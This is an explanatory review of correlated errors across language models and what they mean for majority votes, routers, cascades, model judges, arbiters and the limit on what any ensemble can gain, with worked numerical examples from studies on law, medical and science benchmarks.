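A model built on another inherits much of its training, which probably explains the effect of a shared architecture. The similar errors of models from different companies are harder to explain. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* proposes overlapping internet data, similar post-training and similar architecture as causes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, add distillation, in which developers train one model on another's output.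 None of these studies varied the training of otherwise identical models, so they cannot separate the causes.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* supports its case with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. These correlations are high partly because an error is the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models face the same outcomes. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief.

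Tieman and Markou tested whether models that write similarly also make similar mistakes. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the answers in pairs. If two texts share many sequences, a compression program can store them in much less space together than separately. The researchers corrected the resulting distances for length and character frequency, then compared them with the models' shared mistakes on ten separate benchmarks.

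Pairs of models that wrote less alike shared fewer wrong answers on all ten, although the relationship was weak (an average correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning). Majority votes by five-model panels chosen for their differences in writing gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally accurate panels. Correct answers rose from 71.6 to 72.4. Choosing panels this way needs no answer key, unlike Kohli's weights, but the small gain suggests that the available models do not differ much.

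### Judges that overrate weaker models

Shared errors also distort the scores a judge gives. In a further experiment, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The judges overrated almost every model less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

Suppose a judge answers 80 questions out of 100 correctly, and a weaker model answers 60 of those 80 correctly and misses everything else. Both are wrong on the other 20 questions. If they choose the same wrong option on 60% of these, the judge marks 12 wrong answers as correct, and the weaker model scores 72% instead of its true 60%.

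The judge underrates a stronger model. If the model answers 90 questions correctly, including all 80 that the judge got right, the judge marks its other 10 correct answers as wrong. Even if the model shares 6 of the judge's mistakes on the remaining 10 questions, and the judge marks those as correct, it scores only 86%. The gap between the two models shrinks from 30 points to 14. A panel whose members share these mistakes would distort the scores in the same way, and a reader couldn't detect this from either model's score.

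Similar errors can also affect people directly. The researchers simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview anywhere. When the firms used 20 different language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates, so some of the shared rejections may not have been errors.

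### Accuracy or independence

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether choosing judges from different model families prevents shared mistakes. They had fifteen open models judge whether claims were true and measured false agreement, the share of false claims that both models in a pair accept. False agreement follows the formula given earlier for joint errors, so lowering either the models' error rates or the correlation between their errors reduces it.

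If two judges each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the chance that both accept a given false claim is 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16 = 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

The experiment gave a similar result. Its main comparison used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.36 for pairs from the same family to 0.26 for pairs from different families, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% among individual pairs, so belonging to different families is a poor guide to how well two particular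 judges will work together.

Using probes instead of the models' own yes/no answers reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%, almost entirely because the probes were more accurate. The probes had an unfair advantage, since the researchers trained them on labeled claims, but the result still shows that a second judge can become more useful without becoming more independent.

Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72, both must have accepted the same false claim. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that such contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of the false agreement in written answers, depending on the dataset. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent.

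### Tempting options and faulty answer keys

A high rate of matching wrong answers does not prove that two models have the same flaw. The chance rate of one third on Helm holds only if every wrong option is equally tempting, but exam writers design wrong options around plausible mistakes. *FinExam-10K* (2026) found that on a typical hard finance question, 92% of the wrong votes from a group of models went to one option. If each wrong vote had been equally likely to go to any wrong option, the most popular one would have received about 61%. According to the study, the design of the options may itself produce this agreement.

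Two models may choose the same wrong answer because it is tempting. Tieman and Markou account for this by comparing each pair's matching wrong answers with the wrong answers the other 36 models gave to the same question. This shows which pairs are unusually similar. Because all the answers come from language models, it cannot show whether an option would also tempt people.

A wrong option wins a majority vote whenever enough models choose it, regardless of why their errors coincide. The remedy, however, depends on the cause. A model trained on different data may avoid a mistake that comes from shared data, but it may still get a well-designed trick question wrong.

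A faulty answer key can also make models appear to share an error when they agree on the correct answer. Out of 198 science questions, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six for which a panel of four models gave a unanimous answer that was marked wrong. In two cases, the answer was correct but in a different format from the key. In another, all four models gave an energy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the key gave the same quantity per gram.

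When several models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the question is worth checking, but the key may still be right. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) found 134 of 1,500 questions about images where every readable answer from three models was the same option and the key gave another. They call these candidates for human review, because their models often shared wrong answers. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports a manual check of three suspicious questions, only one of which had independent evidence of a wrong key. The more elaborate statistical method in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) did better, with 81% of the questions it flagged being mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others.

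Faulty answer keys could also explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors. Suppose a test has 20 questions with wrong keys, and two models always give the true answer to them. When both models are wrong on other questions, they give the same answer a third of the time, as chance predicts. If the models are weak and both get 200 of those other questions wrong, their measured match rate is (67 + 20)/220, or about 39%. If they are strong and both get only 40 wrong, it is (13 + 20)/60, or about 56%. The stronger pair looks more alike, although its genuine errors are no more similar.

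Labeling mistakes cannot fully explain why the models' errors coincide. One of the datasets Gorbett and colleagues used consists of simple factual statements with almost no labeling mistakes, and the errors in the models' written answers still had a correlation of 0.28.

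## Sixty-seven models and the most that any combination could gain

Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, so no way of counting their votes could have produced the correct labels for those items. Chen, who ran the matched test of mixing against repetition described earlier, derives from this observation a limit on what any pool of models can gain. Chen's largest pool had 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to small open models.

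### The ceiling

The co-failure rate, β, is the share of questions that every model in a pool gets wrong. Votes and routers always return an answer that one of the models gave, and so does a cascade, which asks a cheap model first and a stronger one only if the first seems unsure. When every model is wrong, whatever answer they return is wrong too, so

accuracy ≤ 1 − β

The oracle reaches this limit exactly. Since the best member's accuracy is 1 − P(best member wrong), the largest possible gain over it is

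(1 − β) − (1 − P(best member wrong)) = P(best member wrong) − β

Combining models can improve on the best one only on questions that it misses and at least one other model gets right. Chen gave 200 MMLU-Pro questions to 15 models. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, missed 30, including 6 that every other model also missed. A combination could therefore gain at most 24 questions, or 0.150 − 0.030 = 0.120 in accuracy.

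On an easier mix of 480 questions, β was almost the same, at 3.3%, but the largest possible gain was only 4.4 points because Claude Opus 4.8 already scored 92.3%, which left fewer mistakes to correct. A low β means the ceiling is high, but the possible gain also depends on how close the best model already is to that ceiling.

Anyone who has graded answers from a pool of models can calculate this limit before building a router. Chen recommends using the lower end of the confidence interval for β, because a small sample may overstate it. For 6 shared failures in 200 questions, the 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 6.4%. If the best model's accuracy is taken as exactly 85%, the gain could then be at most 13.9 percentage points. The system is not worth building if even that gain would not justify the cost of running it.

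### Why correlations between pairs are not enough

Researchers usually judge whether a pool is worth combining by the average correlation between pairs of models. Chen proves that this number cannot determine β once there are three or more models. Four questions are enough for an example:

| Question | Wrong in pool A | Wrong in pool B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No model | Models 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | Models 1 and 2 | Model 1 |
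| 3 | Models 1 and 3 | Model 2 |
| 4 | Models 2 and 3 | Model 3 |

In both pools, every model misses two of the four questions, and any two models miss one together. This is the overlap expected from independent models, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Yet β is 0 in pool A and 25% in pool B.

β limits how accurate a vote can be but does not predict its accuracy. Pool A has the higher ceiling, because a perfect selector would score 100%, but its majority is right only on question 1, so the vote scores 25%. In pool B, the vote scores 75%, which is also the ceiling.

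Chen also tested how well correlations between models predict how often they all fail on the same question. On MATH-500, a standard statistical model based on the average correlation predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.1% of questions. The observed rate was 5.2%, about 2.5 times as high (90% confidence interval 1.7 to 3.4). Using each pair's own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3%. The ratio of the observed rate to the predicted rate grew with the number of models, from 1.0 for two models to 2.5 for all 67.

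The proposed explanation is that some questions defeat every model. Suppose that all models fail on a share h of the questions and err independently, with probability e, on the rest. For m models,

β = h + (1 − h)eᵐ

With h = 5% and e = 20%, two language models fail together on 8.8% of questions and five on 5.03%. Adding language models never brings β below 5%, whereas in the standard model β keeps falling toward zero. The standard model can work well for smaller pools. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* fitted a model of the same kind to 12 language models answering yes/no medical questions, and the fitted model closely matched how often many of them failed at once.

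### What the models got wrong together

Chen measured β on mathematics, programming and science. The pools differ in size because not every model answered every question.

| Test | Models | Questions | Best member | Missed by all | β (95% interval) | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 83.6% | 17 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1%) | 11.2 points |
| Programming contests | 18 | 63 | 82.5% | 5 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6%) | 9.6 points |
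| GPQA Diamond, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 84.6% | 0 | 0% (at most 3%) | 15.4 points |

The figure for MATH-500 is probably too high for the strongest current models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% in Loo's tests. A model with that accuracy would miss only about 7 questions out of 330, so the models in a pool that included it could not all miss the same 17. Part of the difference may be because Chen left out models built purely for long reasoning. Grading errors or a faulty answer key could also explain some of the shared failures.

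The programming result is less open to this objection. Chen kept only problems for which a known correct program passed the same tests, and allowed three times the official time limit so that programs in slower languages would not fail unfairly. But the result is based on only five shared failures.

#### The same science questions without options

If 52 models guessed at random on a multiple-choice question with four options, the chance that all of them would be wrong is 0.75⁵², or about 3 in 10 million. A correct answer from at least one model is therefore weak evidence that any model knew the answer, and some of the possible gain of 15.4 points on GPQA may come from lucky guesses.

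To separate the effect of the question format from that of the subject, Chen removed the options from the GPQA questions and asked 18 models to write their own answers. Five models graded the answers against the answer key by majority vote, and no model graded its own. All 18 models failed on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results, so β was 12.7% (95% interval 6.2% to 22.0%). When the same questions were multiple choice, there were none that every model in the larger pool failed. Among the 11 models that took both versions, the best model's accuracy fell from 91% with the options to 77% without them.

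β depends on how strictly the panel grades. If an answer counts as correct only when every judge accepts it, β rises to 24.1%. If one judge's approval is enough, it falls to 3.8%, or three questions. It stays above zero under every rule. The questions with incomplete results were harder, which suggests that the true rate is higher than the measured one. The change of format clearly matters, but the experiment does not separate the effect of losing lucky guesses from the effect of losing the hints that the options provide.

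### Why routers capture so little of the gain

A router must choose a model before it sees any answers. Chen tested four routers with the 15-model pool on the easier mix of questions. Three learned from past questions, and the fourth was a prompted language model. A negative figure means the router did worse than always using the best model.

| Router | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| Simple classifier using the question's words and subject | 9% |
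| Stronger classifier that predicts whether each model will be right | −9% |
| Classifier that predicts the best model directly | −127% |
| GPT-5-mini with a description of each model's strengths | 0% |

The simple classifier scored 90.6% on new questions, compared with 90.1% for the best model alone. GPT-5-mini sent every question to the model that was best overall. Chen concludes that when strong models disagree, the question contains little information about which one will be right. That is plausible, but the test was small, and the classifier's confidence interval runs from −67% to 50% of the possible gain. No router was trained for the 67-model pool because the stored data did not include the questions.

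Larger studies also find a wide gap. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The best settings scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle, and the top five methods differed by only 0.22 points on average. One of the leading methods, also among the simplest, finds similar past questions and picks the model that did best on them. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), covering 33 models and 21 datasets, reports that several recent routers, including commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

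Lu and colleagues found that routers mostly learn which models are strong in general. This works on ordinary questions but fails when only a usually weaker model answers correctly. Questions that only a few models answered correctly made up 14% of a nine-model benchmark but accounted for 65% of the gap to the oracle. Training on more than ten times as many questions, with larger networks to read them, raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average.

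However, a failed router does not prove that the question lacks useful information. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) separates three quantities: the oracle's gain, the gain of the best possible router that sees only the question, and the gain of a trained router. Each can be no larger than the one before it, but a trained router's poor result does not show how much the best possible router could gain. With eight small models on four benchmarks, the oracle gained 9.7 to 30.7 points, and the strongest trained router gained 1.4 to 2.6.

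#### How much of the oracle's gain is luck

Some of the gap cannot be closed, because the oracle's score includes lucky guesses. If two copies of a model each have an independent 50% chance of being right, the oracle scores 75%. No router could do better than 50%, because nothing in the question indicates which copy will be right.

Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, studied almost this case, with five versions of one vision-language model that differed only in their random training seed. The oracle appeared to gain 0.113, but chance could account for 0.096 of that. Chance seems to matter much less for pools of different models. When Lu and colleagues sampled each of their nine models ten times and counted a model as correct only if most of its answers were, about 93% of the gap between the best router and the oracle remained.

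#### Looking at an answer before choosing

A cascade has information that a router lacks, because the first model has already tried the question. In Chen's version, GPT-5-nano answered each question five times, and if the answers disagreed too much, the question went to Claude Opus 4.8. On new questions, this was 11.4 points more accurate than sending Opus randomly chosen questions at the same cost. The aim was to save money rather than to beat Opus. GPT-5-nano alone scored 74.8% and Opus 92.1%, and the cascade was useful for people who wanted an accuracy between the two at a lower price than Opus.

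### Systems that can exceed the ceiling

The ceiling applies only to systems that return one of their members' answers. It does not cover merged drafts, discussions or tools, such as the programs in Ma and Zhang's tests, because these can produce a correct answer that no member gave at first.

Averaging is another exception. The mean of several forecasts is usually a number that no model gave, and even in multiple choice, averaging the probabilities that models assign to the options can produce an answer that none of them chose. Suppose A is correct and three models prefer B, C and D respectively. Each gives its favorite a probability of 50%, A 40% and the other two options 5% each. All three models are wrong, but A averages 40% and the other options 20% each, so averaging gives the correct answer.

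β also depends on which answers the researchers collected. If each model answers once, a question can count as a shared failure even though one of the models would get it right on a second attempt. Further samples, different prompts or additional models can lower β, and cannot raise it as long as the earlier answers remain available. But they also add wrong answers, which can make the correct one harder to pick out.

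### Choosing members that fail differently

If the available gain depends on which questions the models miss, it makes sense to choose members whose mistakes differ. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* does this with mutual information, a measure of how much a set of answers reduces uncertainty about the correct one. The method needs past questions with known answers:

1. Start with the model whose answers are most informative, which in these tests was also the most accurate.
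2. Add the model that contributes the most information beyond the answers already collected, and repeat until the team is large enough.
3. For a new question, find past questions on which the team gave the same pattern of yes and no answers, and return whichever answer was correct more often.

If the models' errors were independent, the method would select the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, a slightly weaker model from another company can add more than a second strong model from the same company. For medical questions, the method picked GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, while a ranking by accuracy put four OpenAI models first.

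| Error rate | Medical questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 17.1% | 15.1% |
| Most accurate models (five for medicine, six for MMLU) | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| Same number of models, chosen by information | 16.3% | 14.1% |
| All models (12 for medicine, 13 for MMLU) | 18.8% | 17.1% |

The chosen teams beat the best single model by 0.8 and 1.0 points but needed five or six calls per question. These team sizes were the ones that scored best on the test, so a user who had to choose the size in advance might gain slightly less. Using every model was worse than using one, partly because the lookup had too little data. Twelve yes/no answers can form 4,096 patterns, and the method had only about 6,700 past medical questions to learn from.

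Choosing models for their differences with too little regard for accuracy also made results worse. A rule that penalized any similarity between answers chose the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the least accurate of the 12 models, as its second member for medicine. With a plain majority vote, five models chosen this way had an error rate of 22.0%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate. On film reviews, where the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.90, the selection method made little difference.

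*Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) chose teams of three from 11 open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, based on their accuracy, whether they fail on different questions, and whether they divide their probabilities differently among the options. Across seven benchmarks, these teams scored 75.5%, compared with 74.7% when selecting the three models by accuracy alone (95% confidence interval for the difference 0.4 to 1.2 points). Both methods chose the same team on four of the benchmarks, so the whole gain came from the other three. A vote over three samples of the best single model scored 71.9%. Part of the teams' lead over that vote may come from a better way of combining answers, since a formula trained on past questions weighed the models' probabilities, while the vote counted only final choices.

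Tieman and Markou, who chose teams of five only for differences in how the members write, also compared each team with its own members. The results are averages over ten benchmarks:

| Correct answers per 100 questions | Teams chosen for differences | Equally accurate teams |
|---|---|---|
| Average member | 65.5 | 65.4 |
| Majority vote | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Plurality vote | 78.1 | 76.8 |
| Best member | 84.7 | 84.4 |

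The majority vote scores lower than the plurality vote because it gives no answer unless at least three models agree. Both beat the average member easily, but even the plurality vote of the more varied teams scored 6.6 points below their best member. The comparison is fair because Tieman and Markou chose the best member using half of the questions and scored it on the other half, as a user with some graded questions could do.

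The large gap between the average and best members meant that weak models could often outvote a strong one. Selecting varied teams also did little to increase the most that combining their answers could gain. In a related comparison, the varied teams had only 0.39 fewer questions per 100 that all five members got wrong than equally accurate teams did. On Humanity's Last Exam, the varied teams gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 1.2 fewer correct ones, because they more often failed to reach a majority.

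## A law exam where the majority lost to the best model, and how to read disagreement

A majority vote can score lower than the best single model even when the models very rarely all fail on the same question. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Rubén Manrique and colleagues at the Universidad de los Andes gave 15 models without internet access 305 multiple-choice questions that lawyers had reviewed. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The majority vote scored 84.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 90.5%.

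The vote did beat the members' average score of 74.6%. But Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2 also scored above the vote, so a user could have beaten the panel by choosing any of the top four models, without knowing which was strongest.

### How a majority outvotes its strongest members

Gemini got 29 questions wrong and the vote got 48 wrong. Five of those 48 were missed by all 15 models. On each of the other 43, at least one model answered correctly but was outvoted.

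On average, 87% of the wrong votes on a question went to the same option. If wrong votes divided evenly among the three wrong options, five correct votes out of 15 would win, because the other ten would split 4–3–3. With 87% of the wrong votes on one option, the correct answer needs seven or eight. The four strongest models therefore lose whenever most of the others choose the same wrong option. A plain vote gives Command R, which scored 57.7%, as much influence as Gemini.

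The 87% is less striking when few models failed. If two models fail and each picks a wrong option at random, the more popular one still gets two thirds of their votes on average.

Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding both that the group "knows" the answer and that no rule for combining answers can recover it without an answer key. The group's oracle score of 98.4% is no evidence that any model knew the answer, because fifteen random guessers would score 98.7% on four-option questions. And the only rule the paper reports testing is the plain vote, so it doesn't show that other rules would fail.

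For some of the hardest questions, no method of counting votes would help. Two depended on the text of a 2014 resolution that the prompt did not include, and another on a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent to be in the models' training data. On others, the models chose a more concrete option instead of "both" or "none of the above". One question was faulty, with an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

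### Twelve models on medical exams

A larger study had a less lopsided result. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) had 12 models vote on 3,076 medical questions, most of them from licensing and entrance exams.

| | Colombian law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 15 | 12 |
| Average member | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Majority vote | 84.3% | 88.0% |
| Best member | 90.5% | 88.3% |
| At least one model right | 98.4% | 96.5% |

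The vote scored 10 points above the average member in law and 6 above in medicine. In medicine it matched the best model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, because that model was only 7 points above the average. In law it lost to Gemini, which was 16 points above the average.

Asking all 12 medical models cost 10.2 times as much as asking Qwen alone. Nananukul and Kejriwal also tried every possible committee and kept the one that scored best on the test. It had four members, scored 89.4%, 1.1 points above Qwen, and cost 3.1 times as much as Qwen. A user choosing a committee in advance could not have done better. Among the six smaller models, voting did not beat the best single model at any committee size.

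All 12 models missed 107 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight gave the same wrong answer. One question asks whether the Barthel index, a score of how well patients manage daily activities, is by itself an adequate measure of outcome after a stroke. Every model answered "no", but the answer key has "yes". Claude Opus 5.5 judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions, though it may share the other models' mistakes.

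### Scoring the reasoning instead of counting answers

Combining models helped more in *Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other* (Zhan, Zhou and Zhang, 2026). Five small models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, each answered a medical question and explained their reasoning. Every model then scored all five explanations from 0 to 5, and the program returned the answer with the highest combined score. Unlike in a group discussion, no model revised its answer.

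| | HeadQA | MedQA-USMLE | PubMedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B, the best member | 83.6% | 79.0% | 70.6% | 77.7% |
| Vote of all five | 81.1% | 71.9% | 73.2% | 75.4% |
| Peer review by all five | 85.2% | 81.7% | 77.4% | 81.4% |
| Best of 26 peer-reviewed teams | 85.7% | 82.7% | 77.6% | 82.0% |

Zhan and colleagues emphasize the last row, but they picked that team using the test questions. The row above it is a fairer measure, and it still shows a gain of 3.7 points over the best member. More than half of that gain comes from PubMedQA, where GPT-oss-20B was weak and Llama-3.1-8B alone scored 75.4%. Stopping the models from scoring their own answers barely changed the results, so self-preference does not seem to have had much effect.

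With five models, the method takes 30 calls per question, compared with five for a vote. Zhan and colleagues limited each response to 1,024 tokens, and did not test GPT-oss-20B with 30 samples or a higher limit. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests, GPT-oss-20B alone scored 85.3% on the same 1,273 questions from MedQA-USMLE, higher than any of the peer-reviewed teams. The token limit is the most likely reason for the difference. If so, letting the best model finish its reasoning would have helped more on this exam than having four others review it.

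### Giving better models more weight

A simple way to protect strong members is to weight votes by past accuracy. For independent voters and questions with two possible answers, the best weight for a voter with accuracy p is

weight = ln(p/(1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm. This gives Gemini a weight of 2.25 on the law exam and Command R a weight of 0.31. The four strongest models together have a weight of 7.7, enough to beat the nine weakest, which have 6.8. If each model's weight were simply its accuracy, as in Kohli's test, the four would lose by 3.5 to 6.1.

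Each question on the law exam has four options, but most wrong votes go to just one of them, so the two-answer formula is a reasonable guide. A bigger problem is that the formula assumes the models make mistakes independently. If nine models share one mistake, the formula counts it as nine separate pieces of evidence.

A cruder form of weighting gives the weaker models no vote. *BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 359 bioengineering questions with 21 models. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 90.0%, as did a vote of the top three. Votes of the top five and top seven each scored 91.1%, or four more correct answers. Even this small gain may be overstated, because Ye and colleagues ranked the models on the same questions they used to test the votes.

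The best of all 20,349 possible teams of five scored 92.5%. It included Qwen-3.5-0.8B, a model with fewer than a billion parameters. That model's mistakes may differ from the others' in a way that helps the team, but a search across this many teams will also find some that were merely lucky on these questions.

### Asking an arbiter

An arbiter is a model that reads the competing answers and picks one or writes its own. *Debate, Not Voting* (2026) tested arbiters on molecule drawings that three specialized programs had tried to convert into a computer-readable form.

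| Method | Correct molecules |
|---|---|
| Best of the three programs | 46.0% |
| At least two programs agree | 45.9% |
| Plurality vote | 52.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as arbiter | 59.7% |
| Oracle | 60.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 as arbiter | 61.9% |

The gains over the vote are large and statistically clear. Opus also scored slightly above the oracle, although that difference could be due to chance. The published counts imply a test of 1,000 molecules. Opus was wrong on 65 that at least one of the three programs got right, and right on 76 that all three got wrong, so it must have produced some answers itself instead of only choosing among theirs. How much the programs contributed depends on how well Opus reads the drawings without them.

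The arbiter does not have to be a stronger model. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), gpt-oss-120b proposed several possible next actions on a website, and the same model chose one. This beat a majority vote on both benchmarks. Voting among several arbiters worked better still, and used tokens more efficiently than generating more proposals for an ordinary vote. But when most of the proposals already agreed, calling an arbiter sometimes reduced success, so it makes sense to call one only when the proposals are split.

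An arbiter can still be wrong about as often as it is right. When a model's early and final answers to DetectBench puzzles differed, Shen and Yao's panel of three outside models settled 24 of 50 cases correctly.

### Checking against sources and tools

An arbiter that only reads the answers has no new evidence about which one is correct. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an arbiter can get new evidence. Their AI agent had 24 hours to solve each of 20 machine learning tasks. At every step it proposed 15 changes to its program but had time to run only one. The score is 0 for the worst result on record and 1 for the best published one.

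| How the agent chose which change to run | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| A model read the plans and code | 0.711 |
| A model ran small experiments first | 0.729 |
| Ran all 15 and kept the best (not possible in practice) | 0.748 |

Reading the proposals captured about 42% of the possible gain, and running small experiments captured about 70%. The experiments ran within the 24 hours, so the score already reflects the time they took. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote all the proposals and chose among them, so the improvement from 0.711 to 0.729 came from testing the proposals.

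In law, the equivalent is to look up the statute. Manrique and colleagues recommend basing answers on official sources, partly because the models often cited the law incorrectly. GPT-5.4 classified 5,140 citations from the models' free-text answers and found only 53.2% correct. Another 45.2% pointed to a real law that did not support the claim, and 1.6% to a law that does not exist. A legal expert and two students looked up the laws cited in a sample and agreed with GPT-5.4 in 91% of cases, including every case where it had classified a citation as wrong or invented.

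A system could use such a check to discard answers with false citations before a vote, but Manrique and colleagues did not try this. They also did not test models that could look up the law. They cite an American study by Magesh and colleagues in which commercial legal research tools that searched for sources still gave incorrect answers 17% to 33% of the time.

### Declining to answer

A system can also answer only when its members agree and leave the other questions to a person. *Theoria* (2026) tested this with three AI checkers on 185 problems from Humanity's Last Exam. Each checker certified the solutions it judged correct.

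| Rule for accepting a solution | Share of problems accepted | Accepted solutions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| All three checkers certify it | 36.2% | 97.0% |
| At least two certify it | 58.9% | 93.6% |
| At least one certifies it | 75.7% | 89.3% |
| Best single checker | 56.8% | 93.3% |

Requiring all three checkers to agree left two errors among 67 accepted solutions, but a person would have to handle the other 118 problems. Requiring only two to agree did about as well as using the best single checker, so the extra checkers were useful mainly when all three had to agree.

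Even good models can disagree on many questions. On the law exam, the 15 models gave a mix of right and wrong answers to 205 of the 305 questions, so sending every split to a lawyer would mean sending about two thirds of the exam. Sending only the close votes would miss questions on which most models made the same mistake. Kohli's nine judges were wrong on 9% of the items on which they all agreed, so even unanimous answers need occasional checks.

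### Disagreement as a warning about confident errors

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) combines two measures to catch errors that a model repeats in every sample. The first is how much the model's answers to the same question differ in meaning from each other, and the second is how much they differ from the answers of a few other models of similar size. Their sum is the model's total uncertainty. According to MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, the researchers tried several complicated ways of selecting the other models, but simply taking models from different companies worked best.

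To test such a score, researchers use the AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. These are the results on AmbigQA, a set of questions that often have more than one reasonable interpretation:

| Model | Disagreement with itself | Disagreement with other models | Both |
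|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.764 | 0.520 | 0.753 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.716 | 0.506 | 0.768 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.645 | 0.639 | 0.750 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.810 | 0.447 | 0.833 |
| Granite-3.0-8B | 0.644 | 0.488 | 0.661 |

For four of the five models, disagreement with other models was close to useless alone, but adding it to the first signal improved the result for every model except Llama. It probably helps most when a model keeps repeating one answer, because the first signal then has nothing to detect. Ambiguous questions are also a hard test because two models can disagree by interpreting the question differently. MIT News reports that the combined score outperformed other measures across ten tasks, and that comparing models works best when a question has a single correct answer.

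The method cannot detect an error that the other models share. If they all choose the same wrong option, as often happened on the law exam, both signals are low and the answer looks safe.

### Why good advisers usually split

A panel can split even when nothing has gone wrong. Sasahara and colleagues calculate how often a panel that met Condorcet's conditions would still disagree if each adviser were right with probability p. They define visible dissent as at least two votes on each side, because a single dissenter is easy to dismiss.

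If nine advisers are each right 70% of the time, the probability that they all agree is 0.7⁹ + 0.3⁹, or about 4%, so at least one dissents 96% of the time. Visible dissent, meaning at least two dissenters, occurs 80% of the time. The majority is right 90% of the time.

| Accuracy of each of nine advisers | At least one dissents | At least two on each side | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99.0% | 92.6% | 73.3% |
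| 70% | 96.0% | 80.4% | 90.1% |
| 80% | 86.6% | 56.4% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 61.3% | 22.5% | 99.9% |

A divided panel can still have a correct majority. If each adviser is right 80% of the time, a user would see at least two dissenters on more than half of all questions, but the majority would be wrong on only 2%.

#### The crossing point at 80%

As a panel grows, visible dissent and a correct majority both become almost certain. Which one approaches certainty faster depends on the advisers' accuracy. Let K be the number of advisers and q = 1 − p the probability that a given adviser is wrong.

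1. In a large panel, the probability of no visible dissent shrinks roughly like pᴷ, the probability that everyone is right. Allowing for one dissenter multiplies this by a factor that grows only in proportion to K, which is too slow to matter in the long run.
2. When the majority is wrong, the likeliest result is a narrow one, with about half of the advisers on each side. There are roughly 2ᴷ ways to divide a panel like this, and each has a probability of about (pq)^(K/2). The probability of a wrong majority therefore shrinks roughly like (2√(pq))ᴷ.
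3. Visible dissent approaches certainty faster if the first quantity shrinks faster, which requires p < 2√(pq). Squaring both sides gives p² < 4pq, or p < 4q. Since q = 1 − p, this means p < 4/5.

As a panel grows, visible dissent eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority if each adviser is right less than 80% of the time. This first happens with 6 advisers at an accuracy of 60%, 14 at 70% and 32 at 75%. It never happens at 80% or above.

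#### What the margin tells a user

The size of the split still matters. For independent advisers with the same accuracy, the odds that the majority is right depend only on its lead:

odds = (p/q)^(majority votes − minority votes)

If nine advisers are each right 70% of the time, a 5–4 majority is also right 70% of the time, so the user learns no more than a single adviser could have told them. A 7–2 majority is right 98.6% of the time. It is therefore reasonable to trust a narrow majority less, even when the panel is reliable overall.

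These numbers are too optimistic because real models make correlated errors. Correlation often makes a panel agree more than independent models would. If the 15 models on the law exam had made errors independently, at the same accuracies, there would have been only about three questions that all of them got right. There were 95, although part of the difference is because some questions are easy for every model.

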